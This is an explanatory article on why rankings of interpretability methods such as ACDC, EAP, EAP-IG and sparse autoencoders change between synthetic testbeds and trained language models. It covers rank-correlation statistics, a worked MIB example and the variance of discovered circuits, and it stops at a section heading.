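# When rankings of interpretability methods differ between synthetic testbeds and trained language models

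## What interpretability methods are ranked on

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output. They often have several methods for the same task, and they rank these against each other. A ranking needs a standard of correctness, which an ordinary language model doesn't provide, because training sets its weights and nobody wrote down what those weights compute. Researchers therefore build *testbeds*, which are models or datasets built so that the right answer to an interpretability question, called the *ground truth*, is known beforehand. People then want to use the winning method on a *natural model*, one trained in the ordinary way with no structure imposed on it, but the best method on the testbed may not be the best one there.

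### Inside a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The running value of these vectors is called the residual stream. Each layer has two kinds of component that add to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. Because components only add to the stream, the final vector equals the input embedding plus the sum of their outputs, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed. The numbers that components produce on a particular input are called *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

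A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections (*edges*) said to carry out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". The paper traces this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads keep later heads from attending to "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

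To test a claim of this kind, researchers use *ablation*: they replace a component's activation with another value and measure how the output changes. The choice of value affects the results. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant. They instead used the mean activation over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who and preserves the grammar. Another common choice is the component's activation on one specific other input, which is called activation patching.

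If one ablates everything outside a circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives, the result is the circuit's *faithfulness*. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, N is the whole network, C is the circuit with the rest ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's gap. A value of 0 means that it recovers nothing.

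Another unit of analysis is the *feature*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a structure in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept and changes the model's behaviour when manipulated. In practice, a feature is nearly always a direction in that space. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, but some testbeds have it built in.

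### Three families of methods

Researchers use *circuit discovery* to find which components matter for a task. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and dropping the edge if the output barely changes. Testing edges individually is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to an edge's activation by the difference in that activation between two inputs. When the true circuit is known, the natural score is *edge recovery*, usually given as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

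*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are used to find which concepts a model represents. An SAE takes an activation vector a and computes a long list of numbers, f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the vector as W_dec f + b_dec. The entries of f are the *latents*, and each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. Researchers hope these directions line up with the model's features. Training balances accurate rebuilding against the number of latents active at once, whose average is the *L0*. Many rankings in this area compare SAE variants that keep L0 low in different ways. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

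*Input attribution* scores each input word by how much it mattered to the prediction. Gradient-times-input multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME masks or deletes random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. These methods can disagree badly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentiment example in which the token "eastwood" is the most important according to a plain gradient method and the least important according to both gradient-times-input and LIME. At most one of these rankings can be faithful to the prediction, unless the methods mean different things by "important".

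### Six settings, from known to unknown

A *compiled model* is a transformer whose weights are generated from a program instead of learned through training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for short programs written in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that gather information across positions become attention heads. The compiler traces the program into a graph, works out every value each variable could take, and translates each operation separately using a library of hand-made blocks. It then assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual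 stream, with twelve dimensions for the input embedding, one for a flag marking whether the token is "x", and one for the running fraction. One MLP sets the flag, one attention head averages it, and the other two layers do nothing.

In a compiled model, the ground truth covers everything, down to the meaning of each dimension, but the model is less realistic than a trained one. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers have. A method that benefits from the zeros will look better on Tracr models than it should.

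Gupta and colleagues instead propose the *semi-synthetic model*, a transformer trained by gradient descent until it implements a circuit chosen in advance. Their training procedure, strict interchange intervention training, runs the network on one input but replaces one component's activation with the value it has on a second input. Making the corresponding swap in the reference circuit (usually a Tracr program) gives the correct output, and training penalises any departure from it. An earlier version of the technique only swapped components that had a role in the circuit, so the other components could end up performing part of the computation. The strict version swaps those as well and penalises any change in the output. A further penalty keeps the network accurate when there is no swap.

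We therefore know which heads and MLPs belong to the circuit in each resulting model. The models' weights are distributed much like those of naturally trained networks, but the models are tiny and each runs a single algorithm, while a language model runs a great many. The ground truth is also open to some doubt, because components outside the circuit have no effect under mean ablation but do have one under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. Zero ablation seems the likelier problem, because the strictness penalty doesn't stop an unused component from adding a constant, and zeroing the component removes that constant.

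The usual synthetic testbed for SAEs is a set of *synthetic activations*, made without a language model. Researchers generate a set of feature directions, choose at random which features are present in each sample, and add up those directions to get an activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used synthetic features because nobody knows the true features of a real network. It assumed that features are rare, that they outnumber neurons, and that some matter more than others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more than 16,000 features, including correlated and hierarchical ones. With synthetic activations, researchers know every feature's direction and which samples contain it. But the features are linear directions by construction, and no later layer uses the vector, so the features can't influence any behaviour.

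Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their data as a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails when its founding assumption holds by construction, they argue, is unlikely to work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about their small transformers. This is a reasonable way to rule out methods that fail, but a ranking is mostly about which of two passable methods is better, and a method that leads by five points on easy data may not lead on hard data. Even failure on a testbed can be misleading if the testbed is odd in a way that natural models are not. For example, the gradients in the semi-synthetic models were very small, which may handicap methods that depend on gradients.

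*Planted cues* are artificial clues inserted into real data. Bastings and colleagues took three text classification datasets, inserted invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" into some examples, and set the labels of those examples according to the token. To check that the model uses the cue, they tested on a set in which every example has one. A model trained on the mix of modified and original examples scored at least 99.7%, while a model trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Planted cues give ground truth about which tokens matter most in the modified examples, but not about how the model weighs the words of an ordinary sentence. Some evaluations still use fully synthetic data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tests nine attribution methods on images, tables and time series generated so that the importance of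 each input is fixed by design.

*Natural models with hand-found circuits* come next. Here the "right answer" is a careful human hypothesis about an ordinary trained model. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does much better than a naive alternative but fails their most demanding tests. It includes only attention heads because they did not intervene on MLPs. They also found backup heads that copy the name only after the usual name-mover heads are ablated, so which components seem to matter depends partly on the intervention. When a discovery method's result differs from the list of 26 heads, the method may be wrong, or it may have found something the humans missed.

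Finally, methods are ranked on *downstream tasks*, practical jobs such as classifying text, steering a model's output or finding a behaviour that someone has hidden in it. The results show whether a method did the job, but little about whether it described the model's internals correctly. Only the choice of task and any planted behaviour are artificial. An advantage is that simple baselines can compete on equal terms, and they sometimes win. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work in which SAEs did worse than logistic-regression probes, which are classifiers trained on activations from labelled examples.

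### Ranking reversals

A *ranking reversal* occurs when method A beats method B in one setting and loses to it in another by more than the noise. The noise level matters in interpreting *Pando* (2026), which compares interpretability agents on models trained with three different text formats, under three conditions for the explanations that the models give. In the main format, the "relp" agent leads the "gradient" agent in all three conditions, by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. "Gradient" leads in four of the six combinations that use the other two formats, but never by more than 1.1 points. The paper calls the rankings mostly consistent, which is fair only if a one-point difference in accuracy is within the noise.

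Rankings can reverse because the model, the score, or the use changed. To illustrate the first cause, suppose circuit discovery method A relies on gradients and method B patches every edge. On a compiled model, A has an edge AUROC of 0.95 and B has 0.90. On a semi-synthetic model with tiny gradients, A drops to 0.70 and B only to 0.88. Both comparisons use edge AUROC, so the change of model must have caused the reversal.

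Rankings can also change on the same model when the score changes. Suppose that on GPT-2 small, A matches the hand-found circuit better than B, with an edge AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78, but B has a faithfulness of 0.9 against A's 0.7 because it also picks up connections through MLPs. The hand-found circuit leaves MLPs out, so these connections count as errors in B's AUROC, but they raise its faithfulness because they help preserve the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness itself into two scores, since some researchers want the components that help the model do the task and others want every component with a strong effect, including those that push against the right answer.

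The third kind involves a change of purpose. Suppose two SAEs, C and D, are trained on the same layer of the same model. C's latents identify French text with 95% accuracy and D's with 91%. But when an engineer amplifies the matching latent to make the model write in French, D succeeds 60% of the time and C only 40%. This can happen because a latent can track a concept well without having much influence on the model's output. Both measurements may be good, and better scoring would not remove the reversal, because which SAE is better depends on the task. Barez and colleagues describe a related muddle, in which researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by faithfulness, and steering vectors by change in behaviour, although people use all three to steer models.

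Real comparisons often change more than one thing at a time. Mueller and colleagues score natural models by faithfulness, because nobody knows the true circuits, and report edge AUROC for a semi-synthetic model whose circuit they know. If two methods trade places between those results, either the change of model or the change of score could have caused the reversal. Computing faithfulness on the semi-synthetic model as well would separate the two effects.

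*Correction to the paragraph on semi-synthetic ground truth: its last sentence should begin "The second reading seems likelier, given the procedure:".*

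## How to measure whether two rankings disagree

The simplest way to compare two rankings is to check whether the same method comes first in both. This check ignores most of the information in the rankings. The top method may lead by very little, and the lower places matter to anyone who finds the top method too slow to run. A *rank correlation* summarises how far two whole orderings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order).

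### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, replaces every score with a rank, where 1 is the best. Ranking also puts scores with different scales and directions on the same footing, such as an AUROC (higher is better) and a distance (lower is better). If n is the number of methods and dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

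The formula for ρ squares the differences in rank, so a method that moves eight places counts as much as 64 methods that each move one place. A single method that moves many places can therefore largely determine ρ when the list is short.

Kendall's coefficient, τ, looks at pairs of methods. Among n methods there are P = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them have the same order in both rankings and D have opposite orders, then

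τ = (C − D) / P.

A τ of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs keep their order, and that percentage is close to what someone choosing between two methods wants to know. τ is usually closer to zero than ρ on the same data, so a τ from one study is not comparable to a ρ from another.

Ties need some care. In Spearman's method, tied methods share the average of the places they occupy, so four methods tied for places 2 to 5 all get rank 3.5. The shortcut formula is then slightly off. The exact version is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks, r and s:

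ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

In Kendall's τ, a tied pair counts towards neither C nor D, and the usual correction, τ-b, also reduces the denominator to √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)), where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Many ties in published tables come from rounding to two decimals. Giving tied methods the average of their ranks is sensible because a gap that disappears in rounding is probably too small to rely on.

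### Why ten methods leave wide uncertainty

The ρ between two unrelated rankings varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of methods ranked. For ten methods, the standard deviation is one third, and about one unrelated pair in twenty has a ρ of at least 0.65 or at most −0.65.

To get an approximate 95% interval around an observed ρ, one converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1.06/(n − 3)), and converts back. With ten methods and a ρ of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.86. An interval of roughly 0.2 on either side would require about sixty methods, far more than interpretability benchmarks usually compare.

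This interval treats the methods as independent draws from a larger population of methods. That suits a reader who wants to know whether a testbed will rank a *new* method correctly, but for a reader who only cares about the ten methods already in the table, the relevant uncertainty is noise in the scores. The interval is also probably too narrow, because benchmarks tend to include several variants of the same idea, which are not independent.

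### A worked example

Mueller and colleagues provide an unusually good case because they run the same methods on the same task, indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" sentences), in a testbed and in natural models. Their testbed is a semi-synthetic transformer with 6 layers of 4 heads each, trained to implement a simplified version of the circuit for this task. They score the methods by edge AUROC on the testbed and by a faithfulness distance on the natural models. This distance averages the gap between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

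The table below takes its scores from the June 2025 version of their results, for the testbed and two small natural models. The ranks in brackets and the correlations that follow are calculated from those scores. The table covers ten methods and a random baseline. Three of the methods are versions of EAP that differ in the value used for ablation: a mean, the activation on a counterfactual input, or an optimised constant. EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps, NAP scores nodes instead of edges, information flow routes compare vectors without ablation, and UGS learns a mask over the edges.

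| Method | Testbed, edge AUROC | GPT-2 small, distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 (1) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.01 (1) |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 (2) | 0.29 (7) | 0.18 (6) |
| EAP, optimised constant | 0.77 (3) | 0.30 (8) | 0.16 (5) |
| UGS | 0.74 (4) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.03 (3) |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 (5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.15 (4) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.02 (2) |
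| Information flow routes | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.42 (10) | 0.69 (10) |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 (8) | 0.27 (6) | 0.20 (7) |
| Random | 0.44 (9) | 0.75 (11) | 0.72 (11) |
| NAP | 0.30 (10) | 0.38 (9) | 0.33 (8) |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 (11) | 0.02 (1) | 0.49 (9) |

For the testbed and GPT-2, the squared rank differences add up to 189. The shortcut formula for ρ gives 1 − 6 × 189/1320 = 0.14, and the exact formula, which allows for ties, gives 0.12. Of the 55 pairs of rows, 27 keep their order, 21 swap and 7 have a tie, so τ-b is also 0.12. If more decimals broke the ties, ρ could be anywhere between 0.00 and 0.22.

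The testbed's ranking has almost no relation to the one on GPT-2, but it correlates with the ranking on Qwen-2.5 at ρ = 0.69 (τ-b 0.48). The rankings on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 correlate at only ρ = 0.60 (τ-b 0.52). Going by ρ, the testbed predicts the ranking on Qwen-2.5 at least as well as GPT-2, a natural model, does.

These figures are all imprecise. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.53 to 0.68 for the testbed with GPT-2, 0.14 to 0.92 for the testbed with Qwen-2.5, and −0.01 to 0.89 for the two natural models. The intervals overlap heavily, and they are probably too narrow because seven of the ten methods are variants of attribution patching.

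### One method causes most of the disagreement

Exact edge patching, which measures the effects that EAP only estimates, ranks first on GPT-2 and last on the testbed, below the random baseline. This ten-place difference contributes 100 of the 189 in the sum of squared rank differences. On Qwen-2.5, exact edge patching beats only information flow routes and the random baseline. This eight-place drop from GPT-2 contributes 64 of the 85 in the sum for the two natural models.

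Exact patching has only a small lead on GPT-2 (0.02 against 0.03 for four other methods), but the reversal doesn't depend on that lead. EAP with mean ablation beats exact patching on the testbed (0.78 to 0.28) and loses to it on GPT-2 (0.29 to 0.02).

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's poor results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Neither reason seems enough to explain its result of 0.28 on the testbed.

 

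Using fewer examples adds noise, which should on average pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. EAP also treats edges one at a time, yet its three versions score between 0.73 and 0.78. An AUROC of 0.28 still carries information, since reversing the method's ordering would give 0.72. A systematic cause in the testbed, or in how the scores are converted to an ordering, looks more likely than bad luck.

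Removing rows shows how much the correlations depend on the choice of methods:

| Spearman's ρ | All 11 rows | Without random | Without exact patching | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed and GPT-2 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Testbed and Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Including the random baseline raises every correlation, because almost any sensible score ranks it near the bottom. The baseline is a useful sanity check, but nobody is considering using it, so a correlation meant to guide the choice of method should exclude it.

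Dropping exact patching is harder to justify. Its smaller sample is a reason to distrust its scores, but removing the worst outlier after seeing the results will raise almost any correlation. A second method also behaves the same way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. One entry, Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its distance is 0.02 on GPT-2, the same as exact patching, and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5. Adding all five listed entries to the eleven rows lowers the correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 from 0.60 to 0.49. These entries have no testbed score, so we can't tell whether the testbed would have shown any sign of this disagreement.

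### Transfer between natural models as the yardstick

A testbed's correlation with a natural model means little unless we know how well natural models correlate with each other. If two natural models correlate at only 0.6, then 0.6 is as high as we can reasonably expect from a testbed, but if they correlate at 0.95, a testbed's 0.6 shows that it fails to capture something the natural models share.

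The benchmark allows a fairer comparison using the seven of its ten methods that also have scores on two larger natural models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The other three, including exact patching, needed too much compute to run on those models, so the seven were not selected for their results. Across these seven methods, the six pairs of natural models correlate at 0.93 to 1.00. The testbed correlates at 0.47 with GPT-2, 0.62 with Llama-3.1, and 0.67 with both Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. On this evidence, the natural models agree closely with each other about the methods that need less compute, but only moderately with the testbed.

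The gap may come from the change in score rather than the change in model, and the three versions of EAP suggest that the score matters. On the testbed, the mean and optimised-constant versions slightly beat the counterfactual version (0.78 and 0.77 against 0.73), but on GPT-2 they do worse than it by a factor of ten. Faithfulness distance, the GPT-2 score, uses counterfactual ablation, so circuits found with that kind of ablation should do better on it, as Mueller and colleagues point out. Edge AUROC, the testbed score, gives them no such advantage. Leaving out the two disadvantaged versions, along with exact patching and the random baseline, raises the correlation between the testbed and GPT-2 from 0.35 to 0.71. This is again a choice made after seeing the data, and only seven methods remain, so the result is only suggestive.

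The scores in the testbed column also come from one trained model with one circuit. Another training run could change the order, particularly in the middle, where six methods scored between 0.71 and 0.78. The random baseline should average 0.5 but scored 0.44. If chance can move a score by 0.06, much of the order among those six methods may be noise.

### How much circuits change between runs

Most circuit-discovery tables give one score per method and don't show how much it would change if someone repeated the work. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG. They resampled the input data with replacement 100 times, reran the whole discovery procedure each time, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in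 either.

For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the mean overlap between runs was 0.67, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges. The circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 11% of inputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between runs. Llama-3.2-1B was much less stable on the same task, with an overlap of 0.39. The average across all their models and tasks was 0.56, below the 0.8 that they tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

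The size of the problem depends on what one resamples. When Méloux and colleagues used newly generated datasets instead, the overlap for GPT-2 on this task rose to 0.88 and the error fell to 3%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a source of variation that such averages can hide. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A ranking could therefore depend on the mix of templates in the dataset, even with thousands of examples.

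Some of the variation comes from the model and some from the method. Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects on GPT-2 one input at a time and found that the standard deviation was often close to half the mean, while for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. If exact effects vary that little, averaging over 25 inputs leaves a standard error of about 10% of the mean. This is another reason to doubt that a small sample explains exact patching's result, although the figure comes from GPT-2 and may not hold on the testbed. The choice of method can also reduce the variation. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared EAP-IG with their variant, CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, at similar faithfulness.

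Unstable edges don't necessarily make a faithfulness ranking unstable, because very different sets of edges can preserve behaviour about equally well. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of only 0.09, yet their error rates were 20% and 19%. But faithfulness scores can also be noisy. Wu and colleagues show that because faithfulness is a ratio, it can take extreme values on single prompts where the full model's response is small, even if nothing is wrong with the circuit.

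None of these experiments repeats the measurements in the worked example, so their spreads can't serve as its error bars. The closest substitute is a second, private test set with different names and objects, on which Mueller and colleagues scored the same methods. The two test sets give almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.98 on GPT-2 and 0.99 on Qwen-2.5. Other columns are less stable. On the harder science questions with Llama-3.1, for example, the distance for information flow routes went from 0.76 to 0.53. A new test set also shows only the noise in evaluating circuits, not in finding them.

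Noise in either setting pulls the rank correlation between them towards zero. If each setting's ranking correlates at only 0.8 with its own rerun, two settings that truly agreed would also correlate at about 0.8, so the rerun correlation is a rough ceiling on the correlation between settings. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by resampling the discovery data, rerunning every method in both settings, and recalculating ρ each time. They can use the same reruns to check whether noise explains a reversal between two methods. If method A beats method B in 95 of 100 runs on the testbed but loses in 95 of 100 on the natural model, noise from the data is an unlikely explanation. The testbed also needs retraining from several random seeds, because resampling prompts doesn't show whether one set of trained weights is unusual.

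## Circuit discovery on compiled, semi-synthetic and natural models

Since 2023, researchers have ranked circuit-discovery algorithms on all three kinds of model, and the rankings differ by kind. In the clearest case, EAP does at least as well as ACDC at recovering hand-found circuits in natural models, but ACDC beats it by a wide margin on InterpBench's semi-synthetic models. Differences in how the two algorithms score edges partly explain this change.

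### How the algorithms score an edge

The main algorithms all compare a clean prompt, on which the model can do the task, with a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs. In the "Mary and John" sentences, for example, replacing the second "John" with a third name means that neither "Mary" nor "John" is the right answer. The algorithms use the activations on the corrupted prompt as replacement values.

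Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC to automate the patching experiments that people had been running by hand. It starts with a circuit H that equals the whole network G, then works backwards from the output. At each component it tries the incoming edges one at a time. It gives the edge its corrupted value, leaves all previously removed edges corrupted as well, and compares the resulting output with that of the full network. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. ACDC removes the edge for good if

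D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Raising τ gives a smaller circuit, and running ACDC at many thresholds gives the curve behind its AUROC. Each edge needs its own test, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The result can also depend on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues found one task where it did.

Subnetwork Probing selects components jointly. It gives each component a mask w between 0 and 1 and replaces the component's activation with w × clean + (1 − w) × corrupted. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimize the difference between the resulting output and the full network's, plus a penalty for each component kept. Finally, the algorithm rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The standard version masks nodes (heads and MLPs), so researchers who want edges include an edge if it connects two nodes in the circuit. A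 later version masks each edge directly.

EAP estimates the effect of an intervention without performing it. Let a_u be the output of component u on the clean prompt, a′_u its output on the corrupted prompt, a_v the input to a later component v, and m a measure of performance. To first order, swapping in the corrupted value changes m by (a′_u − a_u) · ∂m/∂a_v. The estimated loss of performance is therefore

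score(u→v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges.

A gradient at a single point can be a poor guide to a large change. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient at Z points on the way from the corrupted value a′ to the clean value a:

score = (a − a′) · (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂a, evaluated at a′ + (z/Z)(a − a′) for z = 1, …, Z.

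Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Query Circuits* that plain EAP can be treated as EAP-IG with Z = 1. EAP-IG has two common versions. One moves only the input embeddings along the path and lets the network compute everything else. The other moves the activations, one layer at a time, and takes longer.

A small example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose two edges carry values a and b, and the output is min(1, a + b). Both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so either edge alone can produce the full output.

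| Method | Score of edge a | Score of edge b |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, each edge alone | 0 | 0 |
| ACDC, testing a first | 0 (removed) | 1 (kept) |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, moving both values together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exact patching misses both edges because patching either one alone leaves the output unchanged. EAP misses them because the output is flat around a = b = 1. ACDC removes a and then keeps b, because removing both would change the output. Subnetwork Probing's objective also favors keeping only one edge, since a second would add to the sparsity penalty without better preserving the output. EAP-IG finds both because the output responds to a and b along the first half of the path.

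EAP-IG ranks higher if the ground truth contains both edges, but ACDC ranks higher if the goal is the smallest circuit that performs the task. The choice of criterion matters more in GPT-2 small, which has backup heads, than in a compiled model, where Tracr builds one component for each operation.

### The early comparisons

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing and with HISP, an older pruning method that ranks components by a gradient-based importance score. They used five circuits. Two were in Tracr models, one that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens and one that reverses a list. The other three had been found by hand in natural models. One performs indirect object identification. Another performs the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The third performs a docstring task, in which a smaller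 model predicts the next argument name in a piece of Python documentation.

ACDC had the highest edge AUROC on indirect object identification, greater-than and list reversal, but not on the other two tasks. It scored poorly in absolute terms on both Tracr programs, although it recovered both circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros. One likely reason is that some edges in a compiled model carry a value, such as a token's position, that is the same on both prompts, so swapping it between prompts has no effect but zeroing it does.

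Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC was the best of the three overall, but five circuits are too few to establish this statistically. Even if one method beat another on all five, a signed-rank test paired by task would give a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁵, or about 0.06.

Because the hand-found circuits are uncertain, Conmy and colleagues added a test that needs no known circuit. On induction (continuing a repeated pattern, such as a surname that appeared earlier), they plotted the KL divergence from the full model against the number of edges kept. ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits of more than 20 edges. As a control, they repeated the test on reset networks, which lack the trained ability. Subnetwork Probing and HISP could still lower the divergence on the reset networks when zeros were used as replacement values, which suggests that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding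 circuits that don't exist.

Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced EAP in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) independently compared ACDC and EAP with their own method, CD-T, on the same three hand-found circuits in natural models, in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. CD-T averaged an AUROC of 0.97, and EAP was slightly behind it on greater-than and indirect object identification. ACDC was no better than the other methods on any task, although it often took hours while they took seconds.

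However, Hsu and colleagues scored how well the methods recovered attention heads, and Conmy and colleagues consider scoring by node less appropriate for ACDC, which selects edges. The comparison is good evidence that EAP loses little on these circuits by estimating effects, but weaker evidence that it finds edges better than ACDC.

### ACDC leads on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used more tasks and a ground truth that did not depend on anyone's analysis. They ran five methods on 16 semi-synthetic models. Fourteen do classification tasks, such as flagging spam keywords or removing consecutive duplicates, and two compute a number. The table compares ACDC's edge AUROC with that of the other four methods. The effect size, Â₁₂, is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half.

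| ACDC against | Effect size Â₁₂ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

The second row looks odd because an effect size so close to 0.5 shouldn't be significant with only 16 models. Gupta and colleagues name the unpaired Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, but it would give a p-value of about 0.7 here. Their figures fit a paired signed-rank test. For example, their smallest p-value, for edge-level Subnetwork Probing against EAP, is 0.000031, or 2/2¹⁶. This is the lowest value possible with 16 pairs, and it occurs only when one method wins on every model.

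A paired test is the right choice because every method ran on the same models. It also explains the odd row, since ACDC can have a small lead on most models even though the models differ widely in difficulty. That lead is still fragile, because Gupta and colleagues made ten pairwise comparisons and a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.005. It is safer to treat ACDC, EAP-IG and edge-level Subnetwork Probing as a leading group, with node-level Subnetwork Probing behind them and EAP last.

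Gupta and colleagues contrast the gap between ACDC and node-level Subnetwork Probing with the earlier, inconclusive comparison. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. A method that selects nodes can't reject an unused edge between two components that are both in the circuit, so it collects false positives that an edge-level method can avoid. Edge-level Subnetwork Probing did better than the node-level version (p = 0.016) and came close to ACDC. For someone choosing between algorithms, it is therefore fairer to compare ACDC with edge-level Subnetwork Probing, and that comparison shows almost no difference.

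The ranking of methods also varies between the 16 models. On the model that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, every method except EAP beat ACDC. Gupta and colleagues leave explaining this result to future work.

The ground truth is also uncertain. During training, Gupta and colleagues swapped the components outside the circuit only one at a time. When they later replaced all of these components with their means at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100% across models. They attribute the drops to activations unlike any the models normally produce. Backup behaviour, in which one component outside the circuit compensates for another, could also be a cause. Gupta and colleagues trained their later models with many swaps at once to discourage this, but the ranking comes from the original 16 models. Backups would probably count against ACDC, because it ablates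 many edges together and would have to keep some that are labelled false in the ground truth, so they are unlikely to explain its lead.

### Whether small gradients explain EAP's failure

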